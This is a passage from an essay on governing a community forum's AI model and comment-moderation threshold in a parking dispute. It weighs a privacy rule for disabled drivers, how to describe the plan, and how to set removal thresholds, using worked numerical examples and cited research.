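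Bao and colleagues would make privacy a condition that an answer must meet before anyone compares how helpful it is, and they explain why a designer shouldn't simply weigh the two against each other. A designer might, for example, score each answer from 0 to 10 on both and give helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and privacy 0.3. An answer that names a driver and her medication might get 10 for helpfulness and 0 for privacy, a total of 7. An answer that says only that several drivers need to park outside the pharmacy might get 5 and 10, a total of 6.5, so the assistant would name the driver.

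They also tested four models on 91 invented requests that involved conflicting aims, disagreement between stakeholders or missing information. Only 13.7 percent of the answers handled the difficulty well. They present this to demonstrate a gap in ordinary testing, so the figure is little guide to everyday use. It is still a reason not to leave the forum's rule to the model's judgment.

In a group of ten drivers, a newcomer may be able to identify the one who refused permission once the other nine have spoken openly, so permission may not work as a personal setting even though each driver decides for herself. Fazelpour and Fleisher give a similar example, in which one evaluator sees that an AI's answer becomes a privacy risk when somebody combines it with other data. If the evaluators vote, the others will probably overrule her because they haven't seen the problem. One well-explained warning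 should therefore be enough to delay a change.

This supports keeping the cautious rule until every group accepts a looser one. The drivers' veto is useful here because the existing arrangement protects them during the talks.

The best argument against this is that secrecy could hurt the drivers most. Their case depends on details, such as how far someone in pain can walk, and a strict rule could reduce these to "some members have concerns about access". Meanwhile, a shopkeeper who was privately lobbying the city could use the same rule to avoid questions, and could veto any change that required disclosure. Agonists could add that what counts as private is a political question, and that requiring agreement would make the forum's initial answer hard to change.

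The forum can partly address this by limiting the rule to health and movements, so that it doesn't cover lobbying, and by helping drivers publish what they want people to know. It would still sometimes withhold a detail that might have changed a resident's mind. That is a real loss, but the driver can still tell the story later, whereas disclosing her prescription to the forum can't be undone.

### The default description of the plan

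The groups could spend months looking for a description of the plan that all of them accept, and they would probably end up with a vague one. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that language models may produce polished reconciliations of real disagreements, or retreat into safe abstractions that avoid "deciding whose interests must yield". An example would be "The community wants a street that works for everyone". No one in the forum could object to that sentence, but a newcomer wouldn't learn from it that several people may lose their way of reaching a pharmacy.

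Fazelpour and Fleisher offer a test for how much space to give each view. When competing views are equally well justified, the presentation should be balanced. When there is a justified consensus, space should be proportional, since balance would exaggerate the outliers. The residents' majority is not such a consensus, because the fact that sixty people want a quieter street is not evidence that the drivers are wrong about their own access. The test therefore favors a full account of both cases, along with the numbers. A resident could fairly reply that someone has to decide which views are equally justified, and that the forum has no one to do this.

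The forum could therefore leave the dispute visible and agree only on a procedure. Each group would write the reasons for its own position, the moderators would check the factual claims, and the description would expire after a few months. A group could reject a false account of its own reasons but could not veto another group's reasons.

A strong reply in defense of consensus is that the city may decide only once, even though the summary's wording is easy to change. If a summary misleads people in March, correcting it in June may be too late to affect the decision. The drivers might also gain more if all hundred members endorsed one sentence about the pharmacy than if the summary vividly described a dispute they are losing, because city officials can dismiss ten objectors more easily than a point on which the residents agree. In an open contest, the drivers would still have only ten votes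 at every review.

This is a good reason to look for such a sentence and put it at the top if the groups find one. It is a weaker reason to wait for one, because the assistant will be telling newcomers something in the meantime. But as the city's decision approaches, the forum's ability to revise the wording later helps the drivers less. In the last weeks before the decision, the forum might reasonably require all three groups to accept any change.

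### The moderation threshold

The argument over the threshold for removing comments is partly about facts, some of which the forum can establish. The moderators could run the program on 1,000 old comments, 50 of which raters have labeled abusive. Suppose a threshold of 0.8 catches 30 of the 50 and removes 10 harmless comments, while a threshold of 0.5 catches 45 and removes 60 harmless ones. The lower threshold catches 15 more abusive comments but removes 50 more harmless ones. It is better only for someone who thinks that missing an abusive comment is more than 50/15, or about 3.3, times as bad as removing a harmless one.

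Testing can't settle whether members should accept that tradeoff, but the figures make it much clearer what they disagree about. Personal filters would help only a little, because a member could hide insults from her own screen, but her neighbors would still see what people wrote about her.

The raters may also disagree about the 50 labels. A driver who can manage a few steps might recognize "faker" as an insult that disabled people often hear, while most raters see an ordinary argument about parking. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that adding disabled raters may not be enough, because people gain the relevant understanding by thinking about a disadvantage with others and resisting it, not automatically by belonging to a group. They recommend working with community leaders and advocacy organizations. The forum could also have raters explain their labels and read one another's explanations before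 the moderators count the labels.

After that, a vote that expires in six months seems adequate, because moderators can restore a comment and members can change the threshold when they see how it works. If the forum waited for every group to agree, people content with the current level of abuse could keep it in place just by refusing.

But a vote lets the majority decide how much abuse the minority must tolerate, and anyone who leaves the forum because of that abuse won't be there for the review. The totals can also hide who the mistakes affect. If 40 of the 60 harmless comments were angry posts by drivers, the lower threshold would silence one side of the argument about the street and also influence the next vote on the threshold. On this view, the setting belongs with the privacy rule and should require the drivers' consent.

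This objection is the hardest of the three to answer. The moderators could report mistaken removals separately for each group and let any group that has far more than its share of them suspend the new threshold until the next review. That would restore a limited veto where the evidence supports one. But the moderators would need to know which members are disabled drivers, and the privacy rule stops the assistant from telling them without permission. They could invite people to say so when they appeal, but the count would then miss any disabled driver whose comment was mistakenly removed but who never appealed.
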